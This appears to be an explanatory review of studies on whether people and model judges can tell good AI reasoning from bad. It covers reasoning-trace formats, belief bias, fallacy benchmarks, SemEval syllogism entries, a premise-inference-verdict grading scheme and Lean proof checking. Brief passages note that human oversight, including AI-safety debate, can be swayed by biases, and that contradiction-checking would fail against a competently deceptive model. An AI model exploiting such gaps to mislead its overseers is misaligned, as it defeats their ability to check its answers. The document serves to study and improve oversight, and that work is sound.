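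Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which someone answered correctly although the model had originally been wrong. In 20 of them, the chatbot supported the right answer during the conversation, so the person may only have had to agree. In 40 others, people got the chatbot to contradict itself, worked out the answer by combining its replies, or did both. Someone who doesn't know the subject can still notice a contradiction, but looking for contradictions wouldn't work on a model that is consistently wrong or that deceives people competently.

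Some earlier results were more encouraging. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, people who talked to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on factual questions when they continued the conversation beyond one exchange. The researchers suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy can outperform either the person or the model alone, but it doesn't require the ability to judge the model's arguments, and it helps less as models know more of what people know.

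A contrastive explanation can also compare the AI's reasoning with the answer a person is likely to give. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports that such explanations improved people's own decision-making skills more than one-sided explanations did, without reducing accuracy. This could eventually help readers check answers themselves, but learning a task is different from recognising a wrong answer to a question one can't solve.

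### Traces, summaries and structured steps

An experiment much larger than the one with exam problems found no benefit from showing people an AI's reasoning. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) asked 559 people to solve ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. One problem quotes Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common and asks which of five statements, such as "Jumbo shrimp may not actually be very big", is most similar to it. Participants had to consult a chatbot on every problem before giving their own answer.

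The researchers chose problems on which both models they used had scored five out of ten, so someone who copied every answer would have scored about five. They had predicted that seeing either a full trace or a summary would improve people's scores.

| | Answer alone | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
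| Trust (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Extra confidence when right (points out of 100) | 6.5 | 6.2 | 4.7 |

Summaries increased trust without improving scores. They also didn't help people recognise their own mistakes. In every group, people were only slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and this gap didn't differ significantly between groups.

People who saw full traces solved significantly fewer problems than either of the other groups, yet thought they had done just as well. The traces may not be the reason, because this group used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, while the other groups used GPT-5, which provides only summaries of its reasoning. The two models had scored equally on the problems, but one may have been more helpful in conversation. The group that saw full traces also had to press a button to see the final answer after reading the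 trace, and could continue without seeing it. The comparison between the summary and the answer alone has neither problem, since both groups used GPT-5 and saw its answer without pressing a button.

The full trace was among the most helpful formats for the exam problems. The larger study gives good reason to doubt that showing reasoning generally helps, but the tasks differ. Fernandes and colleagues asked people to solve each problem, and many could make some progress on their own, whereas Palod and colleagues asked people only to judge an answer that most couldn't have produced.

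Existing traces might be unhelpful because models don't write them for readers. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a model divide its solution into self-contained steps, with labels for goals, premises and partial results. Readers could click on a step to highlight the earlier steps it depended on. The format resembles how a logician would break down an argument, so it should make both bad premises and bad inferences easier to find.

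Eighty people each checked solutions to four school-level word problems, two of which the model had got wrong. Those who saw the structured version rated it easier to use (6.09 out of 7, compared with 5.69 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning) and more useful (5.83 compared with 5.43). But they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% in the other group. Neither that difference nor the difference in trust was significant.

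Of the 37 people who saw the structured version, 13 recognised at least one mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 who saw ordinary reasoning. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the structure made mistakes harder to find. Schröppel suggests length may be the cause, since the structured solutions were about three times as long. The model also generated separate solutions for the two formats, so some of its mistakes may have been easier to spot in one than in the other. People who saw the structured version felt better able to check the reasoning, but they were no better at it. Many readers could work out the problems themselves, so the format might help even less when readers can't.

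Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats for reasoning traces. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and used problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format. In one part of the study, they planted one error in some of the traces, either a miscalculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Each participant looked for errors in all six formats of one problem, some with a planted error and some without. Other parts measured how far people would rely on each format and which one they preferred.

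| Format | Preferred it | Reported an error in a correct trace | Found the planted error | Would rely on it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
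| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

When people read plain steps, they found the planted error most often and reported the fewest errors that weren't there. Response bias can't explain both results, because a greater readiness to report errors would also have increased the number of false reports. People also rated plain steps as the format they were most willing to rely on.

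Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred the more elaborate formats although they did worse with them. The evidence for this preference is weak, because 26% and 22% of 50 people are only 13 and 11 people. The false-alarm rates are also based on few responses. The 7.7% for plain steps is probably two people out of 26, and the 20.8% for smaller problems is probably five out of 24.

Readers found errors more often in plain steps than in a plan followed by a solution, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers planted a different error in each trace, and those in the plain steps may have been more obvious. Readers did nearly as well when the question was broken into smaller problems as they did with plain steps, so extra structure doesn't always make errors harder to find.

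This experiment measures whether people can find a bad step, not whether they reject a wrong answer. Each planted error contradicted the problem or an earlier step, or was an arithmetic mistake, so a careful reader could find it without outside knowledge.

### Questions instead of explanations

An AI can also prompt readers to examine an argument for themselves. In the headline experiment, the misleading explanation supported a claim about an "Abort-a-Palooza" by mentioning a bus tour. Instead of asserting that the headline is true because of the tour, the AI could give the same information but leave the inference to the reader by asking, "If Planned Parenthood announced a bus tour, does it follow that it announced an Abort-a-Palooza?"

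Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, asked about 200 people to judge whether statements were logically valid. One group received questions from an AI, another received ordinary "because" explanations, and a third received no feedback. The group that received questions was significantly more accurate on logically flawed statements than either other group.

Asking people a question such as "does it follow?" may make them suspect that it doesn't, so the gain on flawed statements could reflect response bias. To rule this out, we would also need to know how often they wrongly rejected valid statements.

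The task was also to judge logic, so the result doesn't show that questions help people reject false answers. To doubt a false premise like the figure of 44 elevators, readers would need a different kind of question, such as where the figure came from.

Recchia and colleagues used questions of that second kind in another experiment. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them verify its answer. For a Lojban translation, the list included looking up the exact meanings of the two words that differed between the options.

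GPT-4's lists of suggestions didn't help. People who received them got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for those who didn't and 75% for GPT-4 alone. Poor suggestions don't fully explain this result, because when GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought at least one of its suggestions was likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction, though often fewer than half were. In both groups, people became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Being able to look things up therefore doesn't necessarily enable people to check an answer, at least in subjects as technical as these.

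Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design advice based partly on the 2023 experiment, says that questions can help people spot fallacies and rely less on AI when it is wrong. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with actual users. The difference between the two experiments is a good reason to run such tests.

### Correcting the logic or the facts

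If readers can't find a flaw themselves, someone else can point it out. Suppose a speaker says that people should refuse a vaccine because nobody can guarantee that it is completely safe. An opponent could address the facts by giving figures for how rarely the vaccine causes serious harm, or address the argument by pointing out that no medicine comes with such a guarantee.

Researchers who study science denial call these topic rebuttals and technique rebuttals. Schmid and Betsch (2019), in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, compared them in six experiments. Most were about vaccines and one was about climate change, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *News & Views*. Participants heard or read a science denier in a discussion styled as a radio show. The researchers then measured participants' attitudes towards behaviour that science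 supports, such as vaccination, and their intentions to adopt it.

Leaving the denier unanswered had a negative effect on both measures. Either kind of rebuttal reduced the damage, and neither backfired. Combining them worked no better than using one alone. Upworthy Science's *A New Study Explains Why—And How—You Should Respond to Science Deniers* quotes the researchers as saying the two strategies were "equally effective".

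In principle, logical and factual corrections should affect belief differently. Showing that an argument is bad removes a reason to accept its conclusion but isn't evidence that the conclusion is false, so readers should return to what they believed before hearing the argument. New facts could move them further, since figures showing that a vaccine is safe are also evidence in its favour. In practice, a logical correction could match a factual one if people doubt the new facts, or if they treat a speaker's bad argument as a sign that the speaker is wrong.

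Technique rebuttals have a practical advantage over factual ones for people who don't know the subject, because science deniers use the same techniques on many topics. Someone who learns to recognise a demand for perfect safety in an argument about vaccines can also recognise it elsewhere. Each claim needs its own factual rebuttal, and listeners who can't check the denier's facts probably can't check the rebuttal's either.

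However, a technique rebuttal can address more than invalid logic, since Scientific American describes it as unmasking the methods that deniers use to mislead their audience. The experiments tested whether people respond to a flaw after someone else has identified it. An AI's explanation usually comes without an opponent to point out its flaws, and any person or program that did so would first have to identify them correctly.

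## Grading AI justifications with human raters and model judges

Developers often have to grade many explanations, for example to choose between two explanation methods or to train a model to give reasons that people prefer. They usually ask a few people, or another language model (a "model judge"), to give each explanation a single rating for how convincing or how good it is.

Suppose an AI says that Reno, Nevada, is not west of Los Angeles, because most of Nevada lies east of Los Angeles. A rater may give this explanation 4 out of 5 because they already believed the verdict, know that the premise is true, think that it makes the verdict likely, or like short, clear answers. The verdict is wrong, since Reno is about one and a half degrees further west than Los Angeles, but the developer can't tell that from the score.

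### Belief bias in tests of explanations

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tested whether people's beliefs can distort a comparison between explanation methods. The explanations were short Wikipedia passages with highlights on the words that had most affected a model's answer to a question, rather than arguments. One method, gradients, estimates how much a small change to each word would change the model's output. The other, integrated gradients, adds up such effects along a path from a blank input to the real text.

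In one task, 123 people marked the words in the passage that they thought the model had given as its answer. They saw the model's real answer after each question, so they could learn how it tended to answer. But if a model is usually right, people can do well by answering the question themselves and ignoring the highlights. González and colleagues therefore included a deliberately bad model, which answered with the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. The table shows how often people predicted each model's answer.

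| | No highlights | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Bad model | 16% | 69% | 58% |

A researcher who tested only the good model would probably choose integrated gradients, but gradients did 11 points better with the bad model. Without highlights, people gave the true answer to the bad model's questions 48% of the time and the model's answer 16%. They kept relying on what they thought was true, even after seeing many of the model's mistakes.

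In the other task, 48 people saw highlights from two models side by side and chose the model that would work better on new material. When one model was good and the other bad, people chose correctly 89% of the time with gradients and 95% with integrated gradients, which was not a significant difference. When the weaker model was mediocre, they chose correctly 85% of the time with gradients but only 52% with integrated gradients, which is close to guessing.

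González and colleagues attribute these reversals to belief bias, because people can't rely on their own beliefs when a model is bad or when both models are fairly sensible. This is a looser sense of the term than in the syllogism experiments, since highlighted words have no logic to judge. Changing the model also changes the highlights, and integrated gradients may produce less readable ones for weaker models. In the harder comparison, about half of people's comments on the method's highlights called the words irrelevant. The experiment shows that the best method depends on the model, but belief is only one possible reason.

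The paper recommends testing models of different quality, giving clear instructions and enough time, and using material about invented worlds, so that readers have no prior beliefs about it. Some later experiments on written explanations have similar controls, though the researchers may not have taken them from this paper. Park and colleagues paired both right and wrong verdicts with clean and damaged reasoning, and Palod and colleagues used exam problems that most participants couldn't solve. But Herrewijnen and colleagues report that simple ratings are still common.

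People who judge debates between AI systems face the same difficulty. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two systems argue for different answers and a human choose the winner, and they named belief bias as a worry. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 369 people whose decisions shifted, on average, for reasons unrelated to which side was right.

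### Longer explanations get higher ratings

Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, asked 216 people and 14 language models to rate explanations of film recommendations by scoring six statements, including "I am satisfied with the explanation", from 1 to 5. Both groups gave higher ratings to longer explanations (with a correlation of 0.46 for people and 0.51 for models) and to explanations that were harder to read.

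Length may not be the cause, because the researchers didn't vary it separately from content. People rated five kinds of explanation, all written by a language model. The shortest kind averaged about 28 words, and both people and models rated it lowest (3.12 and 2.61). It was also the only kind written with information about how the system had chosen the film. People gave their highest rating, 3.63, to the kind written without information about how the system worked or what the viewer had watched, so the model had to invent any such details. Raters may have liked the extra length, the extra detail or the flattering guesses about their taste. To test the effect of length, researchers could write a short and a long version of each explanation with the same premises and the same inference.

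Human raters also agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance. Their agreement ranged from 0.04 to 0.11, depending on the kind of explanation, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wardatzky and colleagues warn that neither people nor models reliably notice false content, so replacing human raters with model judges would not solve this.

### Early tests of belief bias and fallacies in models

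In *Evaluating Large Language Models with NeuBAROCO* (2023), Ando, Morishita and colleagues found that language models had some of the same weaknesses as people when judging arguments. They gave GPT-3.5 syllogisms and asked whether the premises implied the conclusion, contradicted it, or did neither. The model was right 61% of the time when the terms were letters and 57% when every statement fitted common sense. When at least one statement went against common sense, it was right only 31% of the time, about what guessing among the three answers would give.

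*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after training to follow instructions. It measured how much more accurate a model was when common sense led to the right answer than when the argument used made-up words, such as "zint" and "thade". For invalid arguments, this difference was 4 percentage points for the original GPT-3 and 65 for a later version trained with human feedback. The difference also rose from 3 to 39 points in T5, an open model from Google, and from 5 to 31 in Mistral.

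These figures seem to show that training creates belief bias, but training may instead have made the models good enough at the task for their bias to show. The more accurate GPT-3 models were also the more biased ones, and a model that can barely do the task can't be misled by what an argument is about. GPT-4 was more accurate than its predecessors, at 84%, and still biased, though the paper gives its score for invalid arguments as 41 points in one place and 49 in another.

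Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023), in *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*, tested persuasion instead of judgements of validity. GPT-3.5 argued for 200 claims on controversial topics, sometimes with help from another model that introduced fallacies. When GPT-3.5 was also the listener, it ended up agreeing with 37% of claims if the arguments were fallacious and 29% if they were not. When GPT-4 was the listener, the figures were 67% and 37%. According to the abstract, fallacies convinced the two models 41% and 69% more often, but these rates imply increases of about 28% and 81%.

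The instructions listed false information among the tactics the helper could use, so some of the "fallacious" arguments may have persuaded the listener with false premises rather than bad logic. The topics also had no agreed answers, so a change in the listener's position wasn't necessarily a mistake.

### Resistance to fallacies in LoFa

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, used factual questions to avoid claims with no agreed answer. Their benchmark, LoFa, pairs 1,952 questions with about 19,500 arguments for wrong answers, using ten types of fallacy. A model must first answer a question correctly and keep that answer when told, without any argument, that another is right. It then reads up to three fallacious arguments and answers again after each one. Its resistance score is the share of these trials in which it hasn't switched to a wrong answer after the third argument.

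The table gives some of the scores for one of the four question sets. Equivocation means using a word in two senses as if they were the same.

| Model | All ten fallacies | Equivocation | Appeal to authority | Circular reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 45% | 15% | 42% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 70% | 19% | 81% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 | 48% | 49% | 23% | 53% |
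| GPT-4 | 71% | 65% | 39% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 92% | 74% | 97% |

The larger Llama model resisted most fallacies much better than the smaller one, but was barely better on equivocation. GPT-4 was weakest against appeals to authority. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current ones.

Shen and colleagues conclude that models are more vulnerable to distraction and distortion than to flaws in reasoning. This conclusion depends on how they group the fallacies. Their list puts appeals to authority among the flaws in reasoning and false causes among the distractions, but they seem to swap the two in their results. With the swap, GPT-4's average resistance in this set is 64% for distractions and 78% for flaws in reasoning. With the original list, it is 72% for distractions and 69% for flaws in reasoning, which makes GPT-4 slightly more vulnerable to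 flaws in reasoning.

LoFa also doesn't separate bad logic from false premises. The models that wrote the arguments received invented facts as well as true ones, and Shen and colleagues didn't test valid arguments based on the same invented facts. A model that was persuaded might have followed the logic correctly but accepted a false premise. Resisting an argument is also different from grading it, since a model can keep the right answer without being able to say what is wrong with the argument against it.

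### Separating validity from content in SemEval-2026

The competition SemEval-2026 Task 11 tested more directly whether AI systems can judge validity without being influenced by content. Its syllogisms cover all four combinations of validity and plausibility, as in the 1983 experiments by Evans and colleagues.

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition entry based on a small language model with 4 billion parameters. The model translated each statement into symbolic logic, and a theorem prover (a program that searches for formal proofs) checked whether the conclusion followed. The researchers also tried having the model judge the arguments itself. The "content effect" in the table is the competition's measure of how unevenly a system performs across the four kinds of argument.

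| Who judged the argument | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model, from the original wording | 84% | 14.7 |
| Model, from its translation into logic | 79% | 20.2 |
| Theorem prover, from the model's translation | 96% | 2.3 |

The model translated most arguments into formulas well but judged them badly. Translating them first didn't improve its judgements, possibly because the formulas still contained recognisable words, such as "electronicdevice".

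Other teams also kept the content away from the part of the system that judged validity. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) had a program and a language model identify the form of each syllogism, then looked it up in a list of the 24 valid forms. They got a perfect score on the main English task. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, put the arguments into a standard form before judging them.

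The organisers of SemEval encouraged entries that would help explain where models' reasoning biases come from, but they accepted any solution. A perfect score from a lookup table shows that the whole system ignores content, but its language model may still be influenced by it. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes earlier work that traced how a language model processes syllogisms and found a logical mechanism, which the model's beliefs can contaminate. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports significant belief bias in most of the models it tested.

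### Whether knowing the answer helps a judge

A model judge with access to the correct answer can infer that the reasoning behind a wrong answer contains a bad step, but it still has to find that step.

In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing the correct answer helps models find faulty steps. Four models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, checked 600 items from the PRMBench benchmark with and without the correct answer. The items covered redundant steps, logically unsound steps, and problems such as missing conditions.

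The answer made no significant difference in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was DeepSeek-V4-Flash on redundant steps, where the effect was tiny. On unsound steps, no model's accuracy changed by more than one percentage point.

This was a pilot study with fairly small models, so stronger judges might make better use of the answer. It also tested only correct answers, and a wrong answer that the judge treated as correct might still make it miss bad steps or flag good ones.

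### Separate scores for premises, inference and verdict

Instead of one overall score, a grader can answer three questions:

- **Premises:** Is each stated reason true?
- **Inference:** If the reasons were true, would the verdict follow, be likely, or have little support?
- **Verdict:** Is the answer right?

The table applies these questions to four explanations of whether Reno is west of Los Angeles. The last two columns show the single score out of 5 that each of two imaginary raters might give each explanation. One expects the answer to be "no", because Nevada is east of California, and the other has seen the correct answer.

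| Explanation | Premises | Inference | Verdict | Rater who expects "no" | Rater who knows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes. Reno is at 119.8° west and Los Angeles at 118.2°." | true | follows | right | 2 | 5 |
| "No. Reno is at 117.8° west and Los Angeles at 118.2°." | one false | follows | wrong | 5 | 1 |
| "Yes. Reno is west of Las Vegas." | true | little support | right | 1 | 4 |
| "No. Most of Nevada is east of Los Angeles." | true | likely | wrong | 4 | 2 |

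The two raters rank the explanations in nearly opposite orders, and neither order reflects the quality of the reasons. The rater who knows the answer gives a high score to the comparison with Las Vegas, although it hardly supports the verdict. The other rater gives the best score to an explanation that gets a longitude wrong.

The separate scores also show what needs fixing in each justification. The false longitude needs a fact check. The comparison with Las Vegas should be replaced with a better reason for the same verdict. The remark about Nevada is true and relevant, but the AI should have looked up Reno's own location.

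Separate scores for the premises and the inference can also expose grading mistakes. If a grader marks every premise true and the inference valid, but the verdict is wrong according to the answer key, at least one of these judgements must be mistaken. A single overall score can't reveal this kind of inconsistency.

Developers who need one number, for example to train a model, still have to decide how to combine the scores. An average lets a right verdict make up for a bad reason. Giving credit only when all three scores are good avoids this, but treats an explanation with one wrong digit the same as nonsense. The best rule depends on what the explanations are for.

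### Testing the graders

Before relying on a human or model grader, developers can test it on explanations they have already analysed. These should include valid and invalid arguments for both right and wrong verdicts, with true and false premises in every possible combination. Some right verdicts should be hard to believe, as in the Reno example, because otherwise a grader could do well by favouring believable verdicts.

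Graders should also judge the steps before they see the verdict. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, a wrong verdict made readers more likely to report errors in undamaged reasoning. A grader can check each premise without knowing which answer it supports. To judge the inference, the grader needs to see a conclusion but doesn't need to know what it is about, so the developer can change the names. The argument then becomes "City A is at 119.8° west and City B is at 118.2°, so City A is west of City B".

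The results from Ling and colleagues suggest that model judges grade almost as well without being given the answer. However, changing the names can remove information that an argument relies on. For example, a grader who sees "Country A" instead of "Vatican City" can no longer use the fact that Vatican City is very small.

An evaluation should report a grader's sensitivity separately from its response bias. Suppose one model judge accepts 95% of valid arguments and 45% of invalid ones, while another accepts 75% and 25%. If half of the arguments are valid, both judges are right 75% of the time. But d′ is 1.77 for the first judge and 1.35 for the second, so the first is better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, though it is too lenient (c = −0.76). If the first judge also gives confidence ratings, the developer may be able to correct its leniency by accepting only the arguments it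 is more confident are valid, which would be easier than raising the second judge's sensitivity.

Because the SemEval measure of content effects doesn't make this distinction, it can give a positive score to a judge that content doesn't affect. As Kartáč and colleagues describe it, the measure averages two differences in accuracy, one between valid and invalid arguments and the other between plausible and implausible ones. Suppose a judge accepts every valid argument and 20% of invalid ones, whatever their content. Its accuracy is 100% on valid arguments and 80% on invalid ones, but doesn't depend on plausibility. The differences are 20 and 0, so the judge's content effect score is 10.

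Small tests add a further problem. Even a judge that is equally accurate on all four kinds of argument will seem to have a content effect by chance. Kartáč and colleagues estimate its average size as:

expected content effect ≈ 200 × √(a(1 − a) ÷ (πN))

Here *a* is the judge's accuracy and *N* is the number of arguments of each kind. The main English test had about 48 of each, so an unbiased judge with 98% accuracy would show an effect of about 2.3. Under the competition's scoring formula, an effect that large reduces the judge's score to less than half of a perfect score. Only four entries in that test had a content effect significantly different from an unbiased system's. For a judge with 90% accuracy, a developer would need over 1,100 arguments of each kind to reduce the expected error to 1 point.

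### Costs and objections

Separate scores take more work than a single rating because someone has to divide each explanation into premises and a conclusion, then judge every part. This is manageable for two sentences about a headline but laborious for a reasoning trace with hundreds of steps. Developers could apply the full scheme to a random sample and use quicker checks for the rest.

Asking more questions doesn't guarantee independent answers. Raters in the film study answered six questions, but their answers about whether an explanation would help them spot bad recommendations were closely related to their other ratings. A rater who likes a verdict might also give high marks to the premises and the inference. Assigning each question to a different person would prevent this but would require more raters. The scheme is also untested, so it may not make graders more accurate.

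Because explanations leave premises unsaid, one grader could record a bad inference where another records a false premise. If graders write down any premise they add and score it like the stated ones, they can see whether they disagree about the argument or only about what it assumes.

The scheme allows "likely" as well as "follows" because much good reasoning isn't deductive. Allowing "likely" weakens the check for grading mistakes, because true premises can make a wrong verdict likely, as the remark about Nevada does. It also gives graders more room to disagree. Model judges may not help much. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise conclusions that new information can overturn, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. One model, Qwen3-32B, was less biased when it reasoned at length before answering.

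Developers who only need the verdict to be right have good reason to ignore the explanation when there is an answer key and nobody will read the reasons. But training a model only on its final answers can reward invalid steps that happen to lead to the right answer, as Ling and colleagues point out. An answer key also doesn't help people who later ask the model questions that aren't on it.

A single rating is still useful for finding out what persuades people, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of quality. Comparing it with the separate scores can identify the explanations that need the most attention, those that are convincing but have false premises.

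### What formal proof checking settles

In mathematics, a program can do part of the grading. People or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a program to check every step. If the check succeeds, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions and the accepted axioms, unless the checker has a bug or someone has added an unjustified axiom. The result does not depend on whether a reader finds the theorem believable or the proof clear.

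In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model it has not made public, many of them with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI says the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have to check those arguments in the usual way. For results with Lean proofs, the main question is whether the theorem in Lean matches the one in the manuscript.

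A formal theorem can differ from the manuscript's claim because of a small mistake in a definition or an assumption. Suppose a manuscript claims that every whole number above 5 has some property, but the formal version says "every whole number above 5 and below 5". No such numbers exist, so the formal theorem is true whatever the property is, and its proof will pass the check. Someone who understands both versions has to notice the mistake. A formal proof also can't show that a result is new or important, or that the written argument matches the formal one.

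Kartáč and colleagues found translation errors even in simple syllogisms. In one, the conclusion was about electronic devices that are not computers. The language model translated "not computers" as a new property, "noncomputer", unconnected to the "computer" in the premises, and the system got the answer wrong. All six mistakes that the researchers considered clear errors came from bad translations. Most of the other apparent mistakes came from wrong labels in the data or from sentences with more than one reasonable translation.

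Outside mathematics, an argument's premises are usually claims about the world, which a proof checker can't verify. It would accept both the argument that puts Reno at 117.8° west and the one that puts it at 119.8°, because each conclusion follows from the numbers given.
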